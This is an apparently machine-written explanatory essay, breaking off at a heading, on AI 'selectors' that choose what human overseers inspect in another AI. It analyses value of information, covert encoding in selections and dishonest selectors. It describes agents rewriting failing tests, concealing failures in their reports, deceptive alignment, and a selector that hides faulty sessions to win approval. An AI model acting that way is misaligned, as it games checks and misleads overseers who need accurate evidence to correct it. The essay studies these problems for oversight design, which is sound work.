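# AI systems that choose what a human overseer inspects in another AI, and whether the approach scales

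## Why human inspection is scarce and what a selector does

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does and intervene when something is wrong. The target is the system being overseen, and the overseer is the person or group who must judge it and decide what to do about it. Current AI systems produce and internally compute far more than people can examine. One proposal is to add a selector, a second AI system that picks out the parts the overseer should look at.

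People don't have time to inspect everything in a large AI model. Meta's language model Llama-3.1 70B has about 2.3 million neurons (80 layers of 28,672), which are small computing units whose activity rises and falls with the text the model is processing. At three minutes per neuron, one person would need about 115,000 hours to inspect them all, or 57 working years of 2,000 hours each, and much larger models now exist. Records of behaviour are also very long. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. One collection of their transcripts can hold 400 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), or roughly 300 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need ten working years to read it.

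### What there is to inspect

Interpretability is the effort to understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, beyond observing its outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and see a risk that it will widen as models grow. An overseer trying to narrow this gap has four kinds of material to work with.

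The most obvious thing to inspect is what the target does. For a chatbot, that means its answers. For an agent, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also includes the tools the agent picks, the arguments it passes to them, its plans and its exchanges with other modules, and describes all of this as dense and produced faster than people can review it. This material shows an overseer what happened in the situations that came up, but it doesn't establish why it happened or what the target would do in other situations. An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence on either point, since agents sometimes give reports that conceal their failures.

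Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see this as an opportunity to catch an intention to misbehave, though they grant that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. The reasoning is also hard for people to judge. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), human annotators read such reasoning and tried to predict whether the final answer would be safe. They found that the reasoning was rarely decisive, because safe-looking passages could precede unsafe answers, and passages that flagged a harm could precede safe ones. The half of the annotators who had labelled examples to study beforehand did no better than the rest. One annotator estimated that studying 100 of these examples properly would take at least 12 hours, or about seven minutes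 each.

An overseer can also inspect the internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes. These matter because behaviour can mislead. For example, Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work on internals into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Three minutes per neuron is therefore optimistic, and the 57 years would produce a list of descriptions, many of them wrong or incomplete.

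The last kind of material to inspect is training data, the one that helps trace where a behaviour came from. Some methods search the training text for passages that match an output word for word. Others estimate how the model would have differed if a particular training example had been given more or less weight.

Developers already monitor AI systems' actions, read their written reasoning, test their behaviour and probe their internal activations, according to a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The institute judges that these techniques largely work for today's systems, but warns that they rely on properties that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text.

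### Why more reading is a poor remedy

An organisation could hire more readers or ask each of them to read more, but a reader's attention runs down with use. When agents repeatedly ask for permission, users keep approving but stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent, where a guard is software that decides when the agent must wait for a person's approval. The guard that calls for more oversight has the worse outcome, because its interruptions over routine actions use up attention needed for the dangerous action. These results come from modelling without human reviewers, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how strong it is in people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes a related difficulty, which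 is that auditors will find it hard to stay alert for rare failures when nearly everything they watch is fine.

Overseers can also spend their effort on the wrong checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work contained silent defects, which are faults that raise no error message. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task while their success at finding defects varied a good deal, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had checked enough. This is probably the best argument for a selector, but one that only ranked existing records might not have helped these people. The decisive evidence did not exist until someone ran the right test, so the selector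 would have had to propose that test.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) provides one measurement of how much better selection reduces the number of human checks needed. It tests a statistical rule that learns as it goes which AI prediction tasks gain most from another check. On synthetic data, the rule matched the accuracy of evenly spread checks with up to 22.7% fewer of them. On a real survey with 68 tasks and more than 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%. That is small, but the goal was to estimate quantities such as averages, where any check contributes something. Good selection helps far more when the overseer is searching for a rare fault, because nearly every check drawn at random then contributes almost nothing.

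### One cycle of selection

Suppose a software company's coding agent, the target, finishes 10,000 sessions overnight. An engineer, the overseer, has two hours to decide whether the new code goes live. At seven minutes a session, the engineer can read 17 records. This limit is the inspection budget, the number of items an overseer can examine or the hours the overseer has to examine them. An item is any single thing a person can inspect, such as a session record in this case, or a step in a plan, a clip of behaviour or a component inside the network.

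Suppose that in 30 of the sessions the agent got past a failing test by rewriting the test. If the engineer picks 17 sessions at random, the chance of seeing at least one of those 30 is about 5%.

The selector instead scores all 10,000 records for how useful each would be to the engineer's decision and passes on the top 17 for the engineer to read. If four of these show that the agent rewrote a test, the engineer can hold back the release, bar the agent from editing test files, and ask the selector for more sessions of the same kind. This request starts a second cycle with a narrower question.

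If the selector misses all 30, the engineer spends two hours reading 17 clean sessions, sees nothing to distinguish the agent from a faultless one, and releases the code.

### Choosing, pointing and explaining

Tools that assist an overseer tend to combine several jobs, and a claim about one is easily mistaken for a claim about another. Choosing among cases means deciding which 17 of the 10,000 sessions to show. Pointing means marking a place within a session, perhaps step 212 of 400, where the agent opened the test file. Explaining means stating what happened there, for instance that the agent changed the expected result so that broken code would pass. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) similarly separates the question of which agents deserve scrutiny from the question of how to summarise what an agent has been doing.

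In practice, the jobs differ in how easily the overseer can catch a mistake. The engineer can check an explanation by reading step 212, and a pointer by reading the other 399 steps, which is tedious but possible. Checking the choice among cases would require reading the 9,983 sessions that the selector left out, which is the work the selector is meant to save. A tool may therefore explain very well and still select badly, and its users would have little way of noticing. Research on network internals has the same gap. The three steps that Sharkey and colleagues set out include a test of each description, but they do not determine which of several million components a person should look at first.

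### What stays with the human

A selector leaves the verdict to a person. Many other AI systems take the person's place for that decision, such as a monitor that blocks an agent's action by itself or a model that grades another model's answers during training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in its framework for oversight. The framework separates a task layer, where the AI system does its work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor and intervene, and it allows technology in the oversight layer to support those people. In the paper's hospital example, one AI tool analyses head scans for bleeding, separate software flags possible misdiagnoses, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions.

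The line between selecting and judging is less firm than the diagram suggests. When the selector shows a person 17 sessions out of 10,000, it in effect clears the rest, and no person will check that decision unless someone arranges it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. An engineer who signs off on whatever 17 sessions the selector sends is close to that position. The engineer has real control only to the extent that the selection gives them a fair chance of reaching a different verdict.

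### The informed oversight problem

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the underlying difficulty as the problem of informed oversight. An overseer has to judge an agent's actions without knowing everything the agent knows about whether they were good. This problem can arise even when the agent is no cleverer than the overseer. A student who has copied an essay knows where it came from, but a better-read teacher may not, and a grade based on the essay alone will reward the copying.

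Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) restates the aim under the name "amplified oversight". The target should be judged as well as it would be if a human overseer understood all the reasons behind its output and had unlimited ability to reflect on them. The paper's example is a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than its human judges. Overseers will never have the resources to inspect all the reasons, so a selector relies on the assumption that a few well-chosen ones would lead the overseer to the same verdict as the full set. That assumption is a good one for the copied essay, because the original text alone is enough to decide the grade. It looks much weaker for a move in Go, because the reasons may be spread over thousands of possible continuations, none of them decisive alone.

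Limited attention is also only part of what goes wrong when people supervise AI. In their 2026 account for the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name five bottlenecks:

- people's judgements are biased and shift with the context
- people hold different values and dispute them
- attention runs short, and so does throughput, the amount of material a person can get through
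- people are poor at counterfactuals, that is, at working out what would have happened otherwise
- overseers often lack the expertise to check the work

A selector directly addresses the limits on human attention and throughput. It might help the overseer with counterfactuals by showing two runs of the target that differ in one respect, and it can get around missing expertise when some step of the work is simple enough for a layperson to check. It does not settle disputes about values, and overseers who disagree about what matters will need to see different items. It could also make bias worse, since whoever controls what a person sees can play to that person's prejudices.

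### What the evidence has to show

The approach is worth adopting only if overseers make better decisions after seeing the selected items than after seeing the same number chosen at random or by themselves. Feeling better informed is not enough, because confidence had little relation to success in *Looks Fine to Me*.

The selector must also be honest, or at least unable to gain from dishonesty. A selector that makes mistakes will miss some of the 30 bad sessions, but one built from the same model as the target, or trained to please the engineer, might leave them out systematically. The engineer would see the same 17 clean records in either case. Researchers have tried debate, in which two selectors with opposed goals compete, and have built auditing agents that search a target for unwanted behaviour and report what they find. Experiments are needed to determine whether such measures keep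 a selector honest.

The last question is whether this approach scales. If the 10,000 sessions become ten million and the engineer still has only two hours, the share of the target's work that a person sees falls a thousandfold. Over the same period, the target is likely to become harder to understand, and the selector, which has to keep up with it, also becomes harder to check.

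## Theory: what makes a selection informative, and how this depends on the overseer's preferences

A selector that ranks 10,000 session records by usefulness needs a measure of usefulness. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has one called the value of information, which is how much the overseer can expect seeing an item to improve their decision. The idea goes back to Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), which calculated what a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid. An item's value depends on what the overseer wants as well as on the AI being inspected.

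### The value of inspecting an item

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, write the value of information as a difference between two expectations. For an overseer who might inspect item $i$, the difference is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(i) = \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid x_i\big]\Big] - \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

- $s$ is the true state of the target, for instance which faults it has.
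- $a$ is an action open to the overseer, such as approving or rejecting the target.
- $u(a,s)$ is the utility, a number for how well action $a$ turns out for the overseer when the state is $s$.
- $x_i$ is what the overseer would find in item $i$, which nobody knows beforehand.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an expectation, an average weighted by probability. After the bar, $x_i$ means that the probabilities take the finding into account.
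- $\max_a$ means that the overseer takes the action with the highest expected utility.

The formula takes the expected value of the best decision after seeing the item and subtracts the value of the best decision now.

Suppose a bank must approve or reject a coding agent. Approving it gains 10 and rejecting it gains 0. The agent may have either of two independent faults. Fault A, writing slow code, has probability 0.3 and would cost the bank 5. Fault B, leaking customer records, has probability 0.02 and would cost 200. Without inspection, the expected value of approving is 10 − 0.3 × 5 − 0.02 × 200 = 4.5, so the bank approves.

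The bank has time for one inspection, which will show whether one of the faults is present. If it checks for slow code and finds it, approval is worth 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. If it finds none, approval is worth 6. The bank approves either way, so this inspection is worth 0. If it checks for leaks, there is a 2% chance of finding one, which would make approval worth 10 − 1.5 − 200 = −191.5, and the bank would reject. Otherwise approval is worth 8.5. With this inspection, the bank therefore expects 0.98 × 8.5 = 8.33, which is 3.83 more than it expects without it.

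A shorter way to get the same number is to multiply the probability that the leak inspection changes the bank's action, 2%, by the saving when it does, 191.5, which gives 3.83. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that this method works for any decision with finitely many actions. An overseer's possible later beliefs must average out to the current belief, so on average an inspection doesn't change the expected value of sticking with the present choice, and all of the gain comes from switching. An item that could never lead to a switch therefore has no value for the decision, however much the overseer learns from it.

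A selector that picked the most uncertain item would show the bank the slow-code item and waste the inspection. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, ranges for a yes-or-no question from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The slow-code question has 0.88 bits and the leak question has 0.14.

Suppose a game studio is considering the same agent. Slow code would make its games unplayable, at a cost of 50. The studio holds few customer records, so a leak would cost only 20. Approval is worth 10 − 15 − 0.4 = −5.4, so the studio would reject the agent without further information. Finding no slow code, which has probability 0.7, would raise the value of approval to 9.6, so inspecting for slow code is worth 0.7 × 9.6 = 6.72. Finding no leak would raise the value of approval only to −5, so the studio would still reject the agent, and inspecting for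 a leak is worth nothing.

| | Bank | Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of slow code | 5 | 50 |
| Cost of a leak | 200 | 20 |
| Decision without inspection | approve, worth 4.5 | reject, worth 0 |
| Value of checking for slow code | 0 | 6.72 |
| Value of checking for leaks | 3.83 | 0 |

The agent and the probabilities are the same for both, yet each overseer's best item is worthless to the other.

These values are upper bounds, because they assume an overseer who revises probabilities correctly and then acts on them. Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the full record adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has that record, because it contains no new information. The same is true of a selection from the record. A selector's value therefore depends entirely on the limits of its particular overseer, and only experiments with people can measure it. Guo and colleagues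 cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from adding an explanation.

### Simpler rules for choosing

Computing the value of information requires a probability for every fault and a utility for every outcome, and a selector often has neither. Simpler rules avoid some of this work, but each has a typical way of failing.

| Rule | What it shows first | How it goes wrong |
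|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | items whose content is hardest to predict | many unpredictable things have no bearing on the decision |
| Mutual information with the target's output | parts that best allow a reader to predict the output | it ranks causes of harmless and harmful outputs alike |
| Disagreement between models | items that two models judge differently | both models may overlook the same fault |
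| Anomaly | items unlike the rest | a common fault looks normal |
| Stakes | moments when a wrong action would cost most | small harms may add up |
| Diversity | items unlike one another | a serious problem gets one place, as a trivial one does |

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is more suitable for an engineer who wants to know why an agent did something than for one who must decide whether the action was acceptable.

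Disagreement seems a safer guide, since at least one of two conflicting judgements must be wrong. Shah and colleagues tested this with a person as the second judge. They paired an X-ray classifier with five radiologists, each reading 500 chest images for five conditions, and varied only the rewards for right answers. When correctly finding disease and correctly clearing a healthy patient counted equally, the radiologists' extra knowledge tended to go with better decisions (an average correlation of 0.48). They then made correctly clearing a healthy patient count five times as much. Under those rewards, acting is the better choice only when the probability of disease exceeds 5/6, and a radiologist's opinion rarely moved the probability across that threshold. Among the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion now had no estimated value for the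 decision in 97.4%, against 11.2% under equal rewards, so a selector working by disagreement would have wasted nearly all of the radiologists' time.

The stakes rule does account for the consequences of errors, but its selections depend on whose estimate of those consequences it uses. *Critical states* are situations in which the choice of action matters a great deal. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) proposes showing users the states that a robot's own policy treats as critical. (HIGHLIGHTS, a method for choosing clips of an agent's behaviour, uses a related importance score.) User studies gave promising results, but if the policy doesn't treat a dangerous situation as critical, users won't be shown it and will have to infer the omission from the states they did see.

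Two other methods come closer to the value of information. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) groups the possible states of the world by which action suits them, and chooses tests that show which group the true state is in. Whether the agent writes slow code doesn't change which action suits the bank, so the bank would never test for it. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (2021) chooses the query that most reduces uncertainty about the best decision. This rule also picks correctly for both overseers above. For the studio, checking for slow code removes 0.80 of the 0.90 bits of uncertainty about what to do, and checking for leaks removes 0.03. The rule's weakness is that it measures uncertainty in bits, so it gives doubt about a choice that hardly matters as much weight as doubt about a disastrous one.

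### The best set of items

An engineer with a budget of 17 records needs the best set of 17, and the 17 records with the highest individual values may be a poor set, partly because records can overlap. If either of two records would reveal the leak, each is worth 3.83 to the bank on its own, but the pair is also worth only 3.83, so choosing both wastes one of the 17 places.

Items can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In Howard's bidding problem, a company knows neither its own cost of doing the work, which is between 0 and 1, nor the lowest rival bid, which is between 0 and 2. Learning its cost would raise its expected profit by 1/96. Learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96, because the company could then bid just below it and win. That is 27 times as much, although the rival bid's range is only twice as wide. Learning both would raise expected profit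 by 29/96, slightly more than the sum of 28/96.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give a starker example. Someone must label a case positive or negative, or decline to label it. The two labels are equally likely to be right at the start. A right label scores 1, a wrong one scores −3, and declining scores 0. Two tests are available, each of which matches the truth three times in four. After one test, a label has an expected value of 3/4 − 3 × 1/4 = 0, the same as declining, so either test alone is worth nothing. With two tests, the person labels the case only when the tests agree. Both are right with probability 9/16 and both are wrong with probability 1/16, so the pair is worth 9/16 − 3/16 = 6/16. A selector that builds its set one item at a time, and stops when no single item has any value, would show neither test.

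Overseers of AI systems are probably often in this position, since one ambiguous session rarely justifies holding back a release but three that point the same way might. The studio is a mild example. A leak inspection is worth nothing to it at first, but becomes useful once the studio has ruled out slow code and is inclined to approve. Showing the studio both items is worth 6.86, compared with 6.72 for the slow-code item alone.

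Finding the best set is hard. There are about 10<sup>53</sup> ways to choose 17 records from 10,000. Krause and Guestrin prove that even calculating the value of a single set is intractable in general, and that no fast algorithm can approximate it to within any factor unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. This hardness holds even in simple models where the items are separate clues to a single hidden fact.

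Information gain, the overall reduction in uncertainty, is easier to work with. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives an efficient method for choosing a set that is guaranteed at least about 63% of the best possible gain. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each new item adds less the more the overseer has already seen. The two-test example shows that the value of information lacks this property, so a designer who uses it loses the guarantee, even though it is the right measure because it takes the overseer's decision into account. A reasonable compromise is to score small bundles of records that bear on the same suspicion, so that weak clues can count together.

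### When the choice carries the answer

Selectors that learn to make the target's output predictable can fail in a stranger way. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined L2X, a method that trains two networks together, in *Have We Learned to Explain?* The selector receives a whole image and reveals a few of its pixels, and the predictor must name the image's category from those pixels. When L2X revealed only one pixel of each handwritten digit, the predictor still named 96.0% of the digits correctly.

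One pixel of a handwritten digit doesn't contain enough information to identify the digit reliably. The selector network had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose, and the predictor had learned the code. Jethani and colleagues then scored the same selections with a separate network that had trained on randomly chosen pixels and so had never learned the code. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, about what guessing would achieve. Rewarding accurate prediction from as few pixels as possible was enough to produce the code without anyone designing it.

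A choice can carry a lot of information. These images have 784 pixels, so choosing one pixel can convey up to 9.6 bits, while naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Choosing 17 records out of 10,000 could convey about 177 bits, while a verdict of approve or reject takes one. An engineer who had worked with a selector for months might learn, without quite realising it, that it sends long sessions when it rates the agent badly. The engineer's agreement with the selector would then look like independent confirmation when it only repeated the selector's rating.

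Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, state the problem exactly. Let $y$ be the answer, $v$ the set of items shown, $a$ their contents, and $E_v = 1$ the event that the selector chose this set. The selection encodes the answer when

$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

where $q$ is a probability and $x_v = a$ means that the items in $v$ have contents $a$. In words, learning that the selector chose these items changes the probability of the answer beyond what their contents justify. Their example is a selector that shows a doctor the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it isn't. The doctor can diagnose perfectly well from this and learns nothing about pneumonia.

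By this definition, most selectors that search for faults encode to some degree, because a place among the 17 most suspicious records is itself evidence. That isn't always bad, but the overseer should know where the evidence comes from. Suppose the engineer thinks it equally likely that the coding agent rewrote tests in 30 of its 10,000 sessions or in none. Seventeen clean records drawn at random lower the probability of cheating from 50% to 49%. If the selector has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 30 when they exist, 17 clean records from it lower the probability to 9%. The records look equally clean in both cases, so the extra reassurance comes entirely from the selector's 90% chance of finding a bad session, which the engineer can't confirm from the records.

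Training of this kind can also produce a selector that omits the item needed to interpret the others. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can show the right image but omit the blood test. In oversight, this would be like showing the engineer an edited test file without the earlier instruction to update outdated tests. On synthetic data, three methods that train both networks together included the input that determines which others matter only 24% to 62% of the time. Jethani and colleagues' alternative, REAL-X, included it every time.

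REAL-X trains the predictor on random selections, so the predictor can't learn a code. On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with the separate one, so most of its evidence was in the pixels. Two radiologists compared its selections on 50 chest X-rays with those of three other methods and nearly always ranked REAL-X first.

Checking for encoding is harder than this success suggests. Jethani and colleagues call their separate scoring network EVAL-X, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) builds selections of words that encode a text classifier's predictions and still score well on it. Puli and colleagues explain that the highest possible EVAL-X score goes to a selection that doesn't encode, but an encoding selection can outscore a non-encoding one when a budget limits how many items a selector may show. Human oversight always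 has such a budget. Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, penalizes any dependence between the answer and the choice, and ranks every non-encoding selection above every encoding one. They used it to find encoding in explanations that a language model wrote for its readings of film reviews. The published version reports that the prompt had asked for explanations that did not encode, so instructing the selector not to encode is a weak safeguard.

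### What the selector must know about the overseer

The formula takes the overseer's preferences, $u$, as given. A selector that mistakenly used the bank's preferences for the studio would show the studio the leak item, which is worth nothing to it, instead of the right item, which is worth 6.72.

The bank and the studio are extreme cases, though, and a rough idea of the overseer's preferences may be enough. The leak item remains the better one for the bank until the cost of slow code reaches about 19, nearly four times the true figure. With slow code at its true cost of 5, any leak cost between 8.5 and 250 makes the leak item valuable and the slow-code item worthless. Errors in the estimated costs therefore matter here only if they are large enough to switch which fault could change the decision.

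A selector that doesn't know whether it is serving the bank or the studio can ask. Suppose it considers the two equally likely. Without asking, its best choice is the slow-code item, which has an average value of 3.36. If it asks before choosing, the average rises to 5.28. Asking therefore adds 1.92, and is worthwhile if the time and attention the overseer spends answering are worth less than that. The selector doesn't have to ask about costs, which most people would struggle to put into numbers. It can ask, "Would you still approve this agent if you knew it wrote slow code?", because the bank would answer yes and the studio no.

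*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies this situation as a game in which a person's preferences are private and an AI system can either act or ask. When the system acts, it observes what happens but not how much the person valued it, so it gets no direct information about the preferences. A selector that sends records every night without asking questions is in much the same position. But asking uses up the attention the selector is meant to save. At seven minutes a record, 15 minutes of questions takes up the time the engineer needs to review two of the 17 records.

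When asking the overseer is impractical, Guo and colleagues suggest evaluating information against a class of possible preferences. In the best case, one item is at least as good as another for every decision anyone might face, so the selector can show it without knowing the overseer's preferences. The slow-code and leak items can't be ranked this way, because each is valuable to one overseer and worthless to the other. The selector must then either find out which overseer it is working for or use two places to show both items.

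### Preferences that form during inspection

Asking the overseer works only if they have an answer, and people who evaluate AI output often form their standards as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Developers grading language model outputs kept changing their criteria, and close engagement with the outputs helped them refine those criteria. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) likewise argues that people find it hard to define criteria before they have seen the range of possible outputs. It presents EvalAssist, a tool in which users write evaluation criteria and revise them against examples. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on checking agents' work and lists users' subjective and changing standards of correctness among the difficulties.

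If people form their standards from what they see, a selector influences those standards. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) offers some evidence of this. When domain experts and lay users later wrote criteria while reviewing outputs, some of their earlier themes became less common, possibly because the outputs narrowed their focus and made certain criteria feel more relevant. The paper does not establish how much of this shift was a real change of mind and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. Showing different outputs to different groups and comparing their criteria could separate the two.

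This is a serious difficulty for the value of information. Suppose a selector shows the bank several vivid failures caused by slow code, and the bank raises its estimate of the cost of slow code from 5 to 50. Approval is now worth 10 − 15 − 4 = −9, so the bank rejects the agent. Rejection forgoes a gain of 4.5 under the old costs but avoids a loss of 9 under the new ones. The formula can't determine which costs are right, because it assumes that $u$ stays the same. The new costs are better if the bank learned something true about slow code from the failures, but the old ones are better if the failures only distracted it from leaks.

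Refining criteria against examples is still the best available reply, but it matters who picks the examples. If the selector picks them, it influences the standard by which the overseer will later judge its selections. A random sample avoids this problem. *Who Validates the Validators?* raises the related problem of how to choose outputs for grading that reflect the overall pattern of successes and failures. But with a random sample, the bank could read hundreds of sessions without seeing a leak and never consider how much harm one would do. It would be sensible to form the criteria using a random sample and some invented cases of rare, serious faults, and to write the criteria down before the selector chooses anything. If the criteria change afterwards, the overseer can at least see the change and check whether the decision would be the same under both versions.

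### Whose preferences count

The overseer is often not the one harmed. Suppose a leak mostly harms the bank's customers, and the bank counts only its own share of the harm, which it puts at 8. Approval would then be worth 0.5 even if the agent leaked, so the leak inspection would be worth nothing to the bank. A selector that perfectly served the bank's preferences would never show the item that matters most to the customers.

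*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that the usual definition of AI alignment, acting in accordance with human values, doesn't specify whose values. It treats alignment as a principal–agent problem, the economist's term for the difficulties that arise when one party acts on behalf of another. Combining everyone's preferences can fail some of the people it is meant to include. If the bank and the studio had to make one joint decision, with their costs averaged, checking for slow code would be worth 5.46 and checking for leaks 1.72, so the selector would show the slow-code item, which the bank has no use for.

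*Position* (2026), a paper from a workshop on pluralistic alignment, argues that AI systems should not be aligned to aggregated human preferences, because even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. On that view, a selector that serves its overseer well may only help the overseer reach a bad decision faster.

The objection is weaker against a selector than against a system that acts by itself, because a selector doesn't have to merge anyone's preferences. It can prepare separate selections for the bank, the studio and the customers' representatives, and leave them to argue about the verdict from different evidence. But if the three groups share 17 places, each gets only five or six. Someone must also decide which groups are entitled to a share, and they can't do that with a value-of-information calculation.

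### Faults that nobody listed

The formula can give value only to findings that someone has imagined. If the list of possible states contains only slow code and leaks, an item that would reveal a third fault has no value, because the model gives that fault a probability of zero. In *Value of Information*, an online discussion of the method, a graduate student in operations research calls this the "small world" assumption, that the decision-maker's model is complete and unbiased. The assumption fits AI agents poorly. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are built to be flexible across many uses, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures in advance.

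One reply is to reserve part of the inspection budget for random or anomalous items that the ranking would not have chosen. This loses little information, because the last records a ranking selects are often near-copies of earlier ones. If the first four records already show the agent rewriting tests, a fifteenth record of the same behavior adds almost nothing.

The reserve's chance of finding an unlisted fault depends on how common the fault is. With five random records a night, the engineer has a 41% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one session in ten, and a 5% chance of seeing one that occurs in one session in a hundred. Over 30 nights, the chance of seeing the rarer fault rises to 78%. A random reserve is therefore a good way to discover frequent unexpected faults, but not rare, disastrous ones. Anomalous records are more likely to reveal rare faults, as long as the fault makes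 a session look unusual.

A selector can also learn from the results of earlier checks. The rule in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* ranks each task by an upper confidence bound, which is the most that another check might plausibly be worth. Tasks with few checks rank high because their estimates have wide margins of error, so the rule keeps selecting them. This protects against neglecting a task on the list, but it can't add a kind of fault that no one has thought of.

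Showing the overseer a surprising item is also of little use if the overseer doesn't recognise the fault in it. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people reading a detailed display of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. A fault that violates no stated requirement is presumably even harder to spot.

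## Theory: what a dishonest selector can do, and what limits it

The value-of-information calculation assumes that the selector serves the overseer. A selector that gains when the overseer approves the target can mislead the overseer just by choosing which true records to show.

### Five clean items

Suppose an agent has produced 100 items and the overseer has time to inspect five. The overseer wants to know whether all the items are clean or 20 are faulty. If 20 are faulty, a random draw of five includes at least one of them about 68% of the time. But a selector whose goal is approval can show five of the 80 clean items every time.

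How strongly five clean items support the agent being faultless therefore depends on who picked them. A faultless agent always yields five clean items. Under a random draw, the faulty agent yields them 32% of the time, so the result is about three times as likely from the faultless agent, and an overseer who began at even odds should now be 76% confident that the agent is faultless. With the approval-seeking selector, both agents always yield five clean items, so the odds stay even. An overseer who thinks the two selection methods are equally likely should be 60% confident that the agent is faultless.

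Asking a dishonest selector for more items is an inefficient safeguard. The overseer can't be sure of seeing a fault until the selector runs out of clean items, which takes a budget of 81. The engineer with 10,000 sessions, 30 of them bad, would have to inspect 9,971.

### When silence counts as bad news

Sellers are also tempted to hide unfavorable facts, but economists have shown that this can fail when buyers expect it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer should conclude from a blank label that the box is empty. Once buyers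 think this way, a seller with any apples does best to state the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and whose pay rises with sales. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, and the salesman discloses everything relevant. An engineer could apply the same rule by asking the selector in how many sessions the agent rewrote a test and, if the answer is "at most 200", assuming 200.

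The rule needs conditions that oversight often lacks. Grossman assumes that buyers can verify the seller's statements for free after the sale. But verifying that an agent rewrote tests in exactly 30 of 10,000 sessions would mean reading all of them. Buyers must also know that the seller knows the contents of the box. If a selector may simply have failed to find out, its silence is harder to interpret. Suppose a selector can prove a faultless agent faultless only 60% of the time and can never prove it for a faulty one. Silence then raises the probability of a fault only from 50% to 71%.

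Milgrom's buyer must be able to detect that the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom also considers a buyer who, like the overseer, can take in only $k$ of the salesman's $N$ facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman always shows the $k$ most favourable facts, and the buyer can infer that every fact left out is no better than the worst one shown. When items are either clean or faulty and all $k$ items shown are clean, this inference tells the overseer nothing about the rest, because no item can be better than clean.

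People are also less suspicious than these models require. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told unless they got repeated feedback. An overseer gets no feedback about omitted records unless someone opens them.

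### A listener who can check one thing

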